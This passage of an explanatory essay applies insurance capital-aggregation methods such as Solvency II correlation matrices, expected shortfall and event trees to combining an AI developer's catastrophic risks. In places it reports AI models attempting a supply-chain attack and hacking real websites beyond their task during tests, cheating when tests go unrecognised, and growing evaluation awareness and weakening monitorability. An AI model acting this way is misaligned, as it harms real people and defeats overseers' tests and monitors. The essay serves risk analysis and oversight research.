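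Leaving such a harm out of the sum counts it as zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Choosing a number arbitrarily isn't much better. The developer could instead work backwards and ask how bad the harm would have to be to change the result. Suppose the chance that people permanently lose control of important AI systems, with no deaths, is 0.01% a year. To match the 1,000 expected deaths from biology, this loss would have to be as bad as 10 million deaths. Board members may agree on whether it is better or worse than 10 million deaths even if they could never agree on an exact number.

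Some people will reject even this comparison. They may think that nobody should trade self-government against lives, or that a private company's board has no right to set the terms. The second objection seems stronger, because the people who would bear the loss had no say in those terms. Publishing the break-even figure lets outsiders dispute it, but doesn't give them a say in setting it.

### Equal averages, unequal worst cases

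A product that kills 10,000 people every year has the same expected harm as the developer's misalignment risk. A government can see the product's deaths and ban it after the first year, whereas misalignment would most likely kill no one for thousands of years and then kill a billion people at once. Many people would consider the misalignment risk worse because a catastrophe on that scale might destroy the institutions needed for recovery and leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Others would reply that each death is equally bad for the person who dies, however many others die at the same time.

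The developer can build the first view into the sum by giving larger catastrophes more than proportional weight. If it raised each death toll to the power of 1.2 before multiplying by the probability of the catastrophe, misalignment would count for about 40 times as much as biology, compared with 10 times in the ordinary sum. But the evidence doesn't show whether the power should be 1.2 or 1.5, and any power above 1 makes the total even more dependent on the misalignment estimate.

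The average is also not a possible outcome. In about 95% of years none of the three events would occur, and no combination of them causes 11,100 deaths. A list of the possible losses with the chance of each, like the developer's original table, gives a board a more realistic picture.

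## How insurers combine risks with a correlation matrix

Expected harm is an average over good and bad years. An insurer also has to know how large its losses could be in a very bad year, because it must still pay claims in that year. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurance companies, an insurer needs enough capital to have at least a 99.5% chance of meeting its obligations over the next twelve months. Its capital therefore has to cover the 1-in-200 loss, the amount that a year's losses have at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding.

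Like an AI developer, an insurer has separate assessments of very different risks, such as storms, falling share prices and customers who live longer than expected. Most EU insurers combine these into a total with a "standard formula". The formula uses a correlation matrix, a table with one number for each pair of risks that represents how strongly the two are assumed to move together. *Sensitivity-implied tail-correlation matrices* (Paulusch and Schlütter, 2019) lists similar formulas in American and Chinese insurance rules, in an international capital standard and in banks' own risk assessments.

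### The square-root formula

Suppose an insurer has three risks. On their own, they would require €100 million, €60 million and €40 million of capital. Adding these gives €200 million, but the three worst cases are unlikely to arrive in the same year. The standard formula gives a lower total:

total = √(sum over all i and j of ρᵢⱼ × Cᵢ × Cⱼ)

Here Cᵢ is the capital that risk i requires on its own, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between risks i and j, from −1 to 1. The sum pairs each risk with itself, at a correlation of 1, and counts every other pair twice. If all the correlations between different risks are 0.25, the calculation is:

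100² + 60² + 40² = 15,200

2 × 0.25 × (100 × 60 + 100 × 40 + 60 × 40) = 6,200

total = √(15,200 + 6,200) ≈ 146.3

With correlations of zero the total would be €123.3 million, and with correlations of 1 it would be €200 million. The diversification benefit is the simple sum minus the total, here €53.7 million, or 27% of the sum. Among UK life insurers it has typically been 40% to 60%, so the choice of correlations can matter more than the assessment of any single risk.

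The formula comes from the variance of a sum. A loss's standard deviation measures how far it typically strays from its average, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. For two losses X and Y with correlation ρ,

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2ρ × SD(X) × SD(Y)

If the losses together follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, each 1-in-200 loss is about 2.58 standard deviations above its average, and so is the 1-in-200 loss of the sum. Multiplying the equation by 2.58² therefore turns every standard deviation into a capital requirement:

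C² = C_X² + C_Y² + 2ρ × C_X × C_Y

Taking the square root gives the standard formula for two risks. The formula measures losses relative to their average because insurers set money aside separately for the claims they expect.

Under this formula, unlike the worst-domain rule, reducing any of the risks lowers the total. In the example, cutting the largest requirement by €1 lowers the total by about 85 cents, and cutting the smallest by €1 lowers it by about 55 cents.

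### Where the correlations come from

The main correlations are in an annex to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which established Solvency II:

| | Market | Default | Life | Health | Non-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Default | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Life | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
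| Health | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-life | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Default risk is the danger that a company owing the insurer money fails to pay. Non-life risk comes from policies on things like houses and cars. The correlation between them is 0.5, presumably because a storm could cause huge claims and also bankrupt the reinsurers that agreed to share the cost.

Such round numbers are clearly not direct measurements. According to EIOPA's *The underlying assumptions in the standard formula for the Solvency Capital Requirement* (2014), a guide by the EU's insurance authority, the correlations should bring the formula's total as close as possible to the true 1-in-200 loss of the combined risks. For two risks, that means solving the last equation for ρ:

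ρ = (C² − C_X² − C_Y²) / (2 × C_X × C_Y)

The resulting ρ is a correction factor that can differ from the ordinary correlation between the two losses. Calculating it requires C, the combined loss that the formula is meant to produce. Regulators can avoid this circularity by estimating C once for the industry and giving every insurer the same ρ, but an individual insurer may differ from the industry.

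For risks that seem independent, EIOPA accepts a low correlation instead of zero, since nobody knows exactly how the losses are distributed. It leaves some risks out of the formula because the data are too scarce to calibrate them reliably. By that standard, an AI developer would have to leave out biological weapons and misalignment.

Regulators still revise these correlations. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026) lowers the correlation between falling interest rates and widening spreads from 0.5 to 0.25 in a lower-level matrix, which combines different kinds of market risk. A spread is the extra interest that a bond pays because the borrower might default, and the bond loses value when its spread widens. The European Commission explains that the largest falls in interest rates did not coincide with the largest rises in spreads. Ashurst, a law firm, expects the change to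 apply from January 30, 2027. The regulation doesn't replace the main matrix, and a new test for long-term investments in shares relies on that matrix.

If each of these two risks required €100 million, the change would lower their combined requirement by about 9%, from €173 million to €158 million, with no change in the insurer's investments. The Commission also wants insurers to invest more in the European economy, and it describes the wider reform as removing "unjustified layers of prudence". The evidence may well support the lower correlation, but the case shows why people who benefit from a lower total, as an AI developer assessing itself would, shouldn't be the only ones choosing the correlations.

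### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula is exact for elliptical distributions, such as the normal distribution and the Student's t distribution, which produces extreme outcomes more often than the normal. When risks jointly follow an elliptical distribution, their sum has the same shape as each separate risk, so the 1-in-200 loss is the same number of standard deviations above the average for the sum as for each risk. EIOPA acknowledges that insurance losses are usually skewed, and that extreme losses can occur together more often than a correlation implies.

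Pfeifer and Strassburger, in *Solvency II*, show that the formula can produce large errors even when every input is correct. In their example, two independent losses are each equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. Each has an average of 0.5 and a 1-in-200 loss of 0.995, so each requires 0.495 of capital. With a correlation of zero, the formula gives a combined capital requirement of √2 × 0.495, or 0.70.

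The true requirement is 0.90. The two losses can be plotted as a point in a square with sides of length 1, with one loss measured along the bottom and the other up the side. The total exceeds 1.9 only in the top right corner, in a triangle whose two shorter sides are 0.1 long. The triangle's area, 0.005, is the probability that the total exceeds 1.9. The 1-in-200 total is therefore 1.9, which is 0.90 above the average total of 1. The formula's answer is 22% too low. To correct it, a regulator would have to enter a correlation of 0.65 even though the losses are independent.

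Pfeifer and Strassburger then made the two losses depend on each other while keeping their correlation at zero. The true requirement was 0.93 in a version where high losses tended to coincide, and 0.62 in a version where they tended not to. The formula gives 0.70 in both cases, which is 25% too low in the first and 13.5% too high in the second.

Most real insurance losses are small, but a few are large. In three examples with such losses, the errors ranged from 8% too low to 4% too high, which is tolerable for many purposes. Nobody could have predicted the direction of the error from this skew alone. Pfeifer and Strassburger consider only one choice reasonable for all purposes, a correlation of 1 between every pair of risks, which means adding the requirements. In the three examples, adding them overstates the true requirement by 30% to 48%.

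Even adding can give too low a total. Pfeifer (2013), in *Correlation, Tail Dependence and Diversification*, constructed two losses with these outcomes:

| Loss X | Loss Y | Total | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 150 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 40 | 140 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 50 or less | 40 or less | 90 or less | 99.4% |

Loss X has a 0.5% chance of exceeding 50, and loss Y has a 0.5% chance of exceeding 40, so their 1-in-200 losses are 50 and 40. These add up to 90, but the total loss has a 0.6% chance of exceeding 90, and its 1-in-200 loss is 100. Pfeifer could rearrange only the ordinary years in the last row to give the two losses almost any correlation from −0.95 to 0.79 without changing this result. This is possible because the correlation mostly describes ordinary years, and insurers hold capital for the rare years with extreme losses.

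### Measuring dependence in the worst years

Tail dependence measures more directly whether extreme losses coincide. It is based on the chance that loss Y exceeds a high percentile of its own distribution, such as the 99th, in a year when loss X exceeds the same percentile of its own. Tail dependence is the value this chance approaches as the percentile rises toward 100%. For two jointly normal losses, it is zero unless they are perfectly correlated, so in a normal model sufficiently extreme losses almost never occur together.

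Ignoring tail dependence can lead an insurer to underestimate the capital it needs. *Risk aggregation in Solvency II through recursive log-normals* (Bølviken and Guillen, 2016) simulated an insurer whose ordinary claims and catastrophe claims had a correlation of about 0.25 and also tended to be extreme together. The paper's own method, which allows for skewed losses, underestimated the capital requirement by 10% to 18% when it was given the right correlation but no tail dependence.

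Measuring tail dependence can't replace a full model either. Pfeifer shows that the total requirement can exceed the sum of the separate requirements whether or not the losses are tail dependent. He concludes that any claim about diversification is meaningless without a model of how the losses behave jointly.

Building such a model requires data on years when several things went wrong at once, which are rare by definition. Mittnik (2011), in *Solvency II Calibrations*, examined how regulators set the proposed correlations for different kinds of shares. Forty years of daily prices provide about 10,000 observations, and only the worst 50 for each investment are beyond the 1-in-200 level. If two investments have a correlation of 0.75, only about 14 days would be among the worst 50 for both, and a weaker correlation would mean fewer.

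The regulators calculated a one-year return for every day to get more out of the data. Two consecutive one-year returns share more than 99% of their information, so the extra returns added very little new evidence. Mittnik tested the procedure on two simulated investments that were independent. The estimated correlations in the tail should all have been near zero, but they ranged from about −0.75 to 0.85 and sometimes jumped suddenly. The procedure could also hide real tail dependence. His criticism concerns one part of market risk, where data are unusually plentiful, while no daily observations exist for biological catastrophes.

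### Assumptions that the formula conceals

Under Solvency II, an insurer combines the capital requirements for the five main risks with the square-root formula, then adds the requirement for operational risk, such as fraud or failed computer systems. Solvency II doesn't state a correlation for operational risk, but the addition implies one, which *Operational risk and the Solvency II capital aggregation formula* describes as very high and at odds with the evidence.

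The implied number also differs from one insurer to another. If operational risk had the same correlation r with every other risk, the square-root formula would match the addition when

r = (combined requirement for the other risks) / (sum of their separate requirements)

For the insurer with requirements of 100, 60 and 40, the implied correlation is 146.3/200, or 0.73. For an insurer with requirements of 180, 10 and 10 and the same correlations of 0.25, it is 0.93. The difference has nothing to do with fraud or computer systems. Because the implied correlation is never stated, insurers also have no incentive to gather data about it. The paper proposes stating the correlation openly and setting it at a low to moderate level.

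Another difficulty arises when an insurer combines risks in stages, as it might by combining them first within each country and then across countries. The correlation between two countries depends on the mix of business in each, so a fixed number for the pair becomes wrong when the mix changes. Taylor, in *Risk margins with false correlation matrices*, reports a proof that this method gives a valid total variance only if the correlations at the higher stages are all zero or perfect. A developer would face the same difficulty if it combined the risks from several pathogens into one biological figure and then gave biology a single correlation with cyber.

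A correlation matrix can give the right total for an insurer's current mix of business but misjudge how changes to that mix would affect the total. Paulusch and Schlütter modelled an insurer that used a standard matrix to choose its most profitable mix. Even when the correlations were calibrated to the true distribution of losses, the insurer ended up less profitable and less safe than if it had used that distribution directly. They therefore propose choosing a matrix that also reproduces how the total responds to small changes in the mix. The same flaw would matter to a developer that used a matrix to divide effort between its safety teams.

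### Simplicity, copulas and internal models

Regulators know about these weaknesses and keep the formula anyway. Bølviken and Guillen explain that a full simulation of every risk would take a lot of modelling and programming, which smaller insurers might lack the resources for and supervisors might find hard to check. A more elaborate model also has more parameters, and the data are often too limited to estimate them. A crude formula that supervisors can quickly recalculate may therefore protect customers better than a sophisticated one that only its designers understand. The standard formula was also accurate in one of Bølviken and Guillen's tests, where all the risks were equally skewed and correlations described the dependence.

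Larger insurers can ask their supervisor to approve an internal model instead. Many of these models use a copula, a function that describes how losses depend on each other separately from how large each loss tends to be. The insurer:

1. converts each loss into a rank between 0 and 1, so that 0.995 stands for the 1-in-200 loss
2. chooses a copula, which gives the probability of every combination of ranks
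3. draws a large number of combinations at random and converts the ranks back into losses
4. adds up the losses in each combination and finds the total that only 0.5% of them exceed.

A copula can include tail dependence, and each loss can have whatever distribution fits it best. The first internal models that UK supervisors approved for life insurers used a normal copula or a Student's t copula. The two can have identical correlations, but extreme losses are more likely to coincide under the t copula. Choosing between them requires knowing how losses behave together in extreme years, for which there are few data, so a copula makes the assumption about dependence more flexible but no better supported.

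### The invented developer's 1-in-200 loss

The standard formula requires a loss in money for each domain. At the invented developer's exchange rate of $10 million per death, the biological event costs $10 trillion and the misalignment event costs $10 quadrillion. The cyber event costs $20 billion, and autonomy does no direct harm.

The next step is to find the 1-in-200 loss in each domain. The cyber event has a 5% chance, so its 1-in-200 loss is $20 billion. The biological event has a 0.1% chance. In 99.9% of years biology causes no loss at all, and its 1-in-200 loss is therefore zero. The same is true of misalignment, with its 0.001% chance. The formula gives

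√(0² + 20² + 0² + 0²) = 20

or $20 billion, whatever the correlations. All of it comes from cyber, which makes up less than 1% of the developer's expected harm.

These figures measure losses from zero. Subtracting the average loss first, as insurers do, would give biology a capital requirement of minus $10 billion, which makes no sense.

The formula gives the correct 1-in-200 loss for the whole company, $20 billion, because the chance of a larger loss is below 0.5% a year even with the autonomy event included. But a 1-in-200 loss does not reflect how large any rarer losses would be. That is defensible when setting an insurer's capital, because an insurer that runs out of money fails whether it is short by €1 million or €1 billion. It is a very poor choice for a developer's overall verdict, because people most want the verdict to cover the worst catastrophes.

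A stricter standard would bring the rarer events in, one at a time:

| Standard | Biological | Cyber | Misalignment | Formula's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | $0 | $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| 1 in 2,000 | $10 trillion | $20 billion | $0 | about $10 trillion |
| 1 in 200,000 | $10 trillion | $20 billion | $10 quadrillion | about $10 quadrillion |

The total rises 500-fold at the first step and 1,000-fold at the second, although the developer's risks have not changed. Whoever picks the standard could therefore almost determine the verdict.

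Events below the 0.5% line can also cross it together. Suppose two independent risks each have a 0.4% chance of causing a loss of 100. Each has a 1-in-200 loss of zero, so the formula gives zero for any correlation, and so does simple addition. But the chance of at least one loss is

1 − 0.996² ≈ 0.8%

which is above 0.5%, so the true 1-in-200 loss of the pair is 100. The diversification benefit is minus 100. This is the accumulation problem again, and here even a formula designed for combining risks misses it completely.

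Expected shortfall, which Swiss insurance rules use, avoids both errors. It is the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years. For biology, the catastrophe occurs in a fifth of those years, which gives an average of $2 trillion. For misalignment, it occurs in one in 500 of them, which gives $20 trillion. Cyber's expected shortfall is still $20 billion. The expected shortfall of all the risks together can never exceed the sum of the separate figures, so adding them is always cautious.

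But if an event's chance is below 0.5%, its expected shortfall is 200 times its expected harm. Misalignment therefore makes up about 90% of the sum, as it did for expected harm, whereas the measure the developer would be replacing ignores misalignment.

### Stating dependence pair by pair

With four domains, the developer would need six correlations, and it has no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate any of them. Borrowing a typical value from insurance wouldn't work. Suppose the biological event never happened without the cyber event, which is the strongest possible link between the two. Since cyber events are 50 times as common, most of them would still occur alone, and the correlation would be only

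√((0.001 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.999)) ≈ 0.14

Solvency II's most common value, 0.25, is therefore impossible for this pair. For cyber and misalignment, the maximum is about 0.014. A board member who saw a correlation of 0.01 would probably think the two risks were nearly independent, when they would be very closely linked.

Conditional chances are easier to understand than correlations. The developer can ask how likely the biological event is in a year when the cyber event occurs, and compare the answer with the biological event's overall chance of 0.1%. An expert who doesn't know what a correlation is can still discuss whether the chance would double or stay the same.

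Correlations between pairs of events don't fully determine how likely each combination is. Four events that each either happen or don't can combine in 16 ways. Once the developer knows the chance of each event, it needs 11 more numbers to determine the probability of every combination. The pairwise correlations supply only six, and the other five concern three or four events happening together. However, a simple explanation of how the events depend on each other can supply all 11. The invented developer assumes that the autonomy event triples the chance of each of the other three, which are otherwise independent. It can then calculate the chance and the loss for all 16 combinations without a square root or a copula.

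The most useful insurance practice to borrow is writing these assumptions down. EIOPA published the main assumptions behind the standard formula so that insurers' boards would know them. Each insurer has to compare them with its own risks and tell its supervisor whether they differ significantly, and why. An AI developer could publish a line for each of its six pairs of risks, giving the assumed link, the reason for it and the evidence that would change it. A critic who doubted that cyber and misalignment risks were independent could then dispute a specific claim, and the developer would have to explain any later change to it.

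## How the domains raise one another's risk

A published line for each pair of risks would have to give the kind of link and its direction as well as its strength. Two risks can be linked because they have a common cause, one triggers the other, a single safeguard protects against both, or the same faulty evidence went into both estimates. These links call for different responses. For example, better alignment would prevent a cyber attack launched by a misaligned model, but it might not prevent an attack if misalignment and cyber risk merely have a common cause.

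### Four kinds of link

Skill at writing software raises several risks at once. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as very capable at software engineering and cybersecurity, and noted that this made it better at working around restrictions. The same skill makes the model more useful to criminals and harder to contain if it is misaligned, and turning criminals away reduces only the first of these risks.

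In July 2026, misalignment led to cyber risk while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the cyber skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had real internet access, as was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, and it ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that it attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software or services that the victims rely on. The incident is evidence about both misalignment and cyber risk, but an overall risk estimate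 should count any damage from such an attack only once.

Many safeguards work only while the developer controls the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, user checks or monitoring, so a failure of computer security becomes a biological risk. Anthropic names theft of weights in its recommendations for both of its weapons thresholds. It had also removed some of Claude Opus 4.6's training data to limit dangerous abilities, but in February it thought a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo this by training the model further. Anthropic's security aimed to stop most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders.

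Risk estimates that rely on the same flawed evidence can be wrong together, even if the events they describe are unrelated. Anthropic's February audit relied in several places on Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models to run or score tests. Opus 4.5 also monitored for misaligned actions when staff used Claude for coding. A blind spot in Opus 4.5 could therefore have made the audit too reassuring and the monitoring too weak. Anthropic trusted the evaluator models mainly because of dozens of hours of human review.

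Correlation is the same in both directions, so it can't show which event raises the risk of the other. For the invented developer, the correlation between the autonomy and biological events is about 0.009. Preventing the autonomy event would lower the overall chance of the biological event from 0.104% to 0.1%, but preventing the biological event would leave the chance of the autonomy event at 2%. Each event is still evidence of the other. In a year with a biological event, the chance that the autonomy event has also occurred is 5.8%, because biological events are more common in years with an autonomy event.

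### What an amplifier adds

If automated research speeds up every other threat, as Anthropic fears, it is an amplifier. To calculate the effect of an amplifier, let H be the expected harm in a year without it. If the amplifying event has a chance p and multiplies every other chance by k, then

expected harm = (1 − p) × H + p × k × H = H × (1 + p × (k − 1))

For the developer, p is 2% and k is 3, which gives a factor of 1.04. Expected harm rises from 11,100 to 11,544 deaths a year. Of the extra 444 deaths, 400 come from misalignment, 40 from biology and 4 from cyber. Autonomy had no row in the expected-harm table, but it causes this whole increase, which is more than four times the expected harm from the catastrophic cyber attack.

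The increase is only 4% because it is an average over all years, and 98% of them don't include the autonomy event. In a year that does, expected harm is 33,300 deaths. The multiplier of 3 is a guess. If it were 10, the total would be 13,098 deaths, and if it were 51, the event would double the original total.

One kind of amplification could either raise or lower the total risk. In February, Anthropic considered how its own progress might speed up other developers, who could train on its models' outputs or learn from leaked ideas, and might have weaker safeguards. Faster progress leaves less time to study AI and regulate it, but Anthropic thought the acceleration could also reduce risk, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It called the acceleration a meaningful caveat to its findings of low risk but gave no value for the multiplier k, which would lower the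 total if it were below 1.

Anthropic estimates that sabotage could have about half the expected harm of the other catastrophes, because it treats sabotage as making them more likely. If sabotage raises their likelihood by 50%, their expected harm rises from H to 1.5H, and sabotage is responsible for the extra 0.5H.

This figure describes how bad sabotage would be if it happened. Anthropic discusses its likelihood separately, so "half" is not sabotage's share of the current risk. If the chance of sabotage were 2%, the same reasoning would add only 1% of H. The figure also leaves out sabotage that makes a catastrophe more severe without making it more likely.

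A developer may not know whether an amplifier is already at work. METR had extensive non-public data from Anthropic and still couldn't settle whether the company's models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold is less than the invented developer's autonomy event. But if the developer's board thought there was a 10% chance that the event had already begun, its estimate should be

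0.1 × 33,300 + 0.9 × 11,544 ≈ 13,720 expected deaths.

### Counting the same harm twice

The factor of 1.04 is correct only if the other estimates leave out the autonomy event. The developer specifies in its table that they do, but real teams may not make this clear. A biologist estimating the chance of a catastrophe next year would naturally allow for faster AI progress. If all three teams had done so, the correct total would be 11,100, and multiplying by 1.04 would count 444 deaths twice. If only the misalignment team had done so, the correct total would be 10,000 + 1.04 × 1,100, or 11,144.

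The error can also arise in writing up the results. With the amplifier included, the rows for biology, cyber and misalignment are 1,040, 104 and 10,400, for a total of 11,544. Adding a row of 444 for autonomy would count the same deaths twice and raise the total to 11,988. The developer can give autonomy its own row only if the other three rows keep their values without the amplifier.

The benefits of safety projects overlap for the same reason. Preventing the autonomy event would avert 444 expected deaths a year, and preventing the misalignment event would avert 10,400. Preventing both would avert 10,444 rather than their sum, 10,844, because either project alone would avert the 400 deaths that come from the autonomy event making misalignment more likely.

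To avoid these errors, the developer can ask each team for two probabilities, one for a year in which the autonomy event occurs and one for a year in which it doesn't. The two answers also give the multiplier, which can differ between domains.

### Fewer bad years, but worse ones

A closer link between two risks can make the chance of at least one catastrophe look better. For events A and B,

chance of at least one = chance of A + chance of B − chance of both

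If each event has a 10% chance, the results are:

| How the events are linked | Both happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 19% |
| Moderately linked | 5% | 15% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

Each event's own probability is the same in every row. As the link gets stronger, the two events happen in the same year more often, so more years have neither. A company that reported only the chance of at least one catastrophe would therefore appear safer as its risks became more closely linked.

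This may seem to contradict the earlier result, since the autonomy event raises the developer's chance of at least one direct catastrophe from 5.10% to 5.30%. It does so because an amplifier raises the single chances, which the table holds fixed. To isolate the effect of the link, take the developer's raised chances of 0.104%, 5.2% and 0.00104%, and compare the developer with an imaginary one whose three events have those chances but are independent:

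| | Independent | Linked by the autonomy event |
|---|---|---|
| At least one direct catastrophe | 5.2996% | 5.2992% |
| Two or more | 1 in 18,300 | 1 in 17,100 |

The link hardly changes the chance of at least one catastrophe, but it makes two or more about 7% more likely.

Expected harm is the same in both columns unless one catastrophe makes another worse. If a cyber attack shut down hospitals during a pandemic and doubled the deaths to 2 million, the overlap would add 58 expected deaths a year for the developer, compared with 54 if the events were independent. This difference is small, but it would be much larger if society could recover from either catastrophe alone but not both.

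### When models recognize tests

Mistakes in evidence can cluster in the same way. Suppose each of the four teams rates its domain "low" and has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one team is wrong is 18.5%, and the chance that all four are wrong is 1 in 160,000. If all four rely on the same method and are wrong only when it fails, both chances are 5%. The overall verdict is then wrong less often, but when it is wrong, all four ratings are wrong.

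Models that recognize tests could cause this kind of failure. A model might behave better than usual during a test of honesty, or hide what it knows during a test of biology. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which come from tools that read a model's internal state. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

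A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one test. Adding a line to the instructions saying that the test was part of a benchmark cut this to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it gives a reason to doubt good results from tests that a model can easily recognize.

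A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. When Järviniemi and colleagues simulated the AISI incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Recognizing tests can therefore make results misleading in either direction, so a single correction factor won't fix them.

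Monitoring models in use might catch what tests miss, but monitoring is getting harder too. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. If tests and monitoring both get worse as models improve, a developer can't assume that monitoring will make up for unreliable tests.

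Multiplying two estimates can hide a shared error. When Anthropic split misalignment risk into attempt and success in April, it described its sources of evidence as "often independent", but it used tests of the model's covert abilities for both parts. Here is an invented case in which those tests have a 10% chance of being misleading:

| | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
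| Tests are sound (90%) | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Tests are misleading (10%) | 11% | 55% | 6.05% |
| Average | 2% | 10% | 0.65% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.2%, less than a third of the correct 0.65%. Anthropic's August argument depends even more explicitly on covert abilities. Thezvi notes that the company concedes many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

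The developer can use the amplifier formula to account for doubts about its evidence. If there is a 20% chance that the true probabilities are all five times its estimates, expected harm rises by a factor of 1 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.8, from 11,544 to about 20,800. This increase reflects the developer's weaker grounds for believing that the world is safe, not a change in the actual danger.

### Event trees and Bayesian networks

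An event tree starts with one event and branches at each step into the things that could happen next. The chance on each branch assumes that everything earlier on the path has happened, so multiplying along the path gives the chance of the whole sequence. For stolen weights, the developer might estimate:

1. a 1% chance of theft in a year
2. a 5% chance that the weights reach someone who wants a biological weapon
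3. an 80% chance that this person removes the remaining safeguards
4. a 10% chance that they then make a pathogen
5. a 25% chance that it causes a catastrophic epidemic.

The product is 0.001%, a hundredth of the developer's 0.1% estimate for biological risk. The biological team would have to say whether its 0.1% already includes this path. The tree also shows that halving the chance of theft would halve the risk from this path, which a correlation between cyber and biology could not show.

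Murray and colleagues' cyber models use a similar chain of steps but stay within one domain. In August, Anthropic described a chain of steps in words to argue that it would probably stop reversible harm from misaligned models inside the company. It reasoned that a model would have to try many times, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then step in. thezvi doubts that dangerous attempts would stand out from the misbehavior that companies already detect and tolerate. A model skilled at hiding could also make several steps fail at once, so the probability assigned to each step has to account for that skill.

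A Bayesian network is a diagram of several causes and effects, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Each event has a table giving its chance for every combination of its direct causes. The invented developer's network has three arrows, from autonomy to each of the other domains. It requires seven numbers, one for autonomy and two for each of the others, while listing the chances of all 16 combinations would require 15. A flawed test can be added to the diagram, with arrows to every finding that relies on it.

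The number of judgments rises quickly as links are added. If misalignment can also trigger cyber attacks, and cyber attacks can lead to biological ones, the developer needs 11 numbers. An event with five direct causes needs 32. The arrows also can't form a loop, so they can't directly show risks that feed back into themselves. For example, a misaligned model might steal its own weights, and the theft might then make further misaligned actions easier. To show this, the developer would have to draw separate events for earlier and later periods, which adds still more numbers.

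### Joint scenarios and stress tests

Joint scenarios and stress tests require fewer probabilities. A joint scenario describes several failures happening together, such as a cyber attack on hospitals during an epidemic. Analysts estimate the chance and harm of the whole scenario, which captures harms that make each other worse. But detailed scenarios can seem more likely than they are, and adding overlapping scenarios together counts the same harm twice.

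In a stress test, people assume that a failure has already happened and work out what would follow. The developer's board could suppose that someone has stolen the model's weights and ask all four teams which of their safeguards would no longer work. If three teams name the same filter, the board has found a shared safeguard without estimating any probabilities.

Anthropic used this approach to test its monitoring in a pilot reported in February. It gave the AI model that supervises its coding agents 187 artificial records containing subtle attacks, and the supervisor caught 91% of them. This figure estimates how often the supervisor would catch an attempted attack, regardless of how likely an attempt is. It may not hold for real attacks, because another model generated parts of the records. Anthropic has also deliberately trained misaligned models to study how misalignment arises.

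| Method | What it shows best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree | How one failure leads to another | A chance for every branch |
| Bayesian network | Several causes, including shared errors in evidence | Many more numbers with each added cause |
| Joint scenario | Harms that make each other worse | Stories that overlap or seem too likely |
| Stress test | Safeguards that fail together | No estimate of how likely the failure is |

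The judgments take a lot of work to collect, as Murray and colleagues found with their ransomware scenario. Few people know enough about both pathogens and model security to judge how one affects the other. A developer with limited time could start with stress tests, which take little work, and build a network only for the links they reveal.

All four methods also miss links that nobody thinks of. In August, Anthropic claimed that its threat modeling was sufficient, based on eight pathways to harm from misalignment. thezvi objects that having these eight under control proves little about unexpected pathways, because Anthropic had thought specifically about how to handle the eight. As an example of what the company missed, thezvi cites an evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a later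 review prompted by events at OpenAI. A developer could check its own list by asking outsiders to write scenarios without seeing it, then counting how many are not on the list.

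## Verdicts reached by judgment, without a formula

Anthropic has published two Risk Reports under its current policy, in February and August 2026, and used no aggregation rule in either. It weighed the evidence on each threat, described the risk in a few words, and then wrote a short conclusion about the overall risk.

### The February 2026 verdict

In February, Anthropic rated four threat models, its term for described routes from AI to catastrophe:

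| Threat model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research in key fields | "Very low" |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

The section on overall risk is two sentences long. Anthropic first states that risks are low for each of these threat models, with the "difficult-to-analyze caveat" that its own progress may speed up other developers. It then concludes that its work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to do beneficial things. The executive summary contains the same two statements without the caveat.

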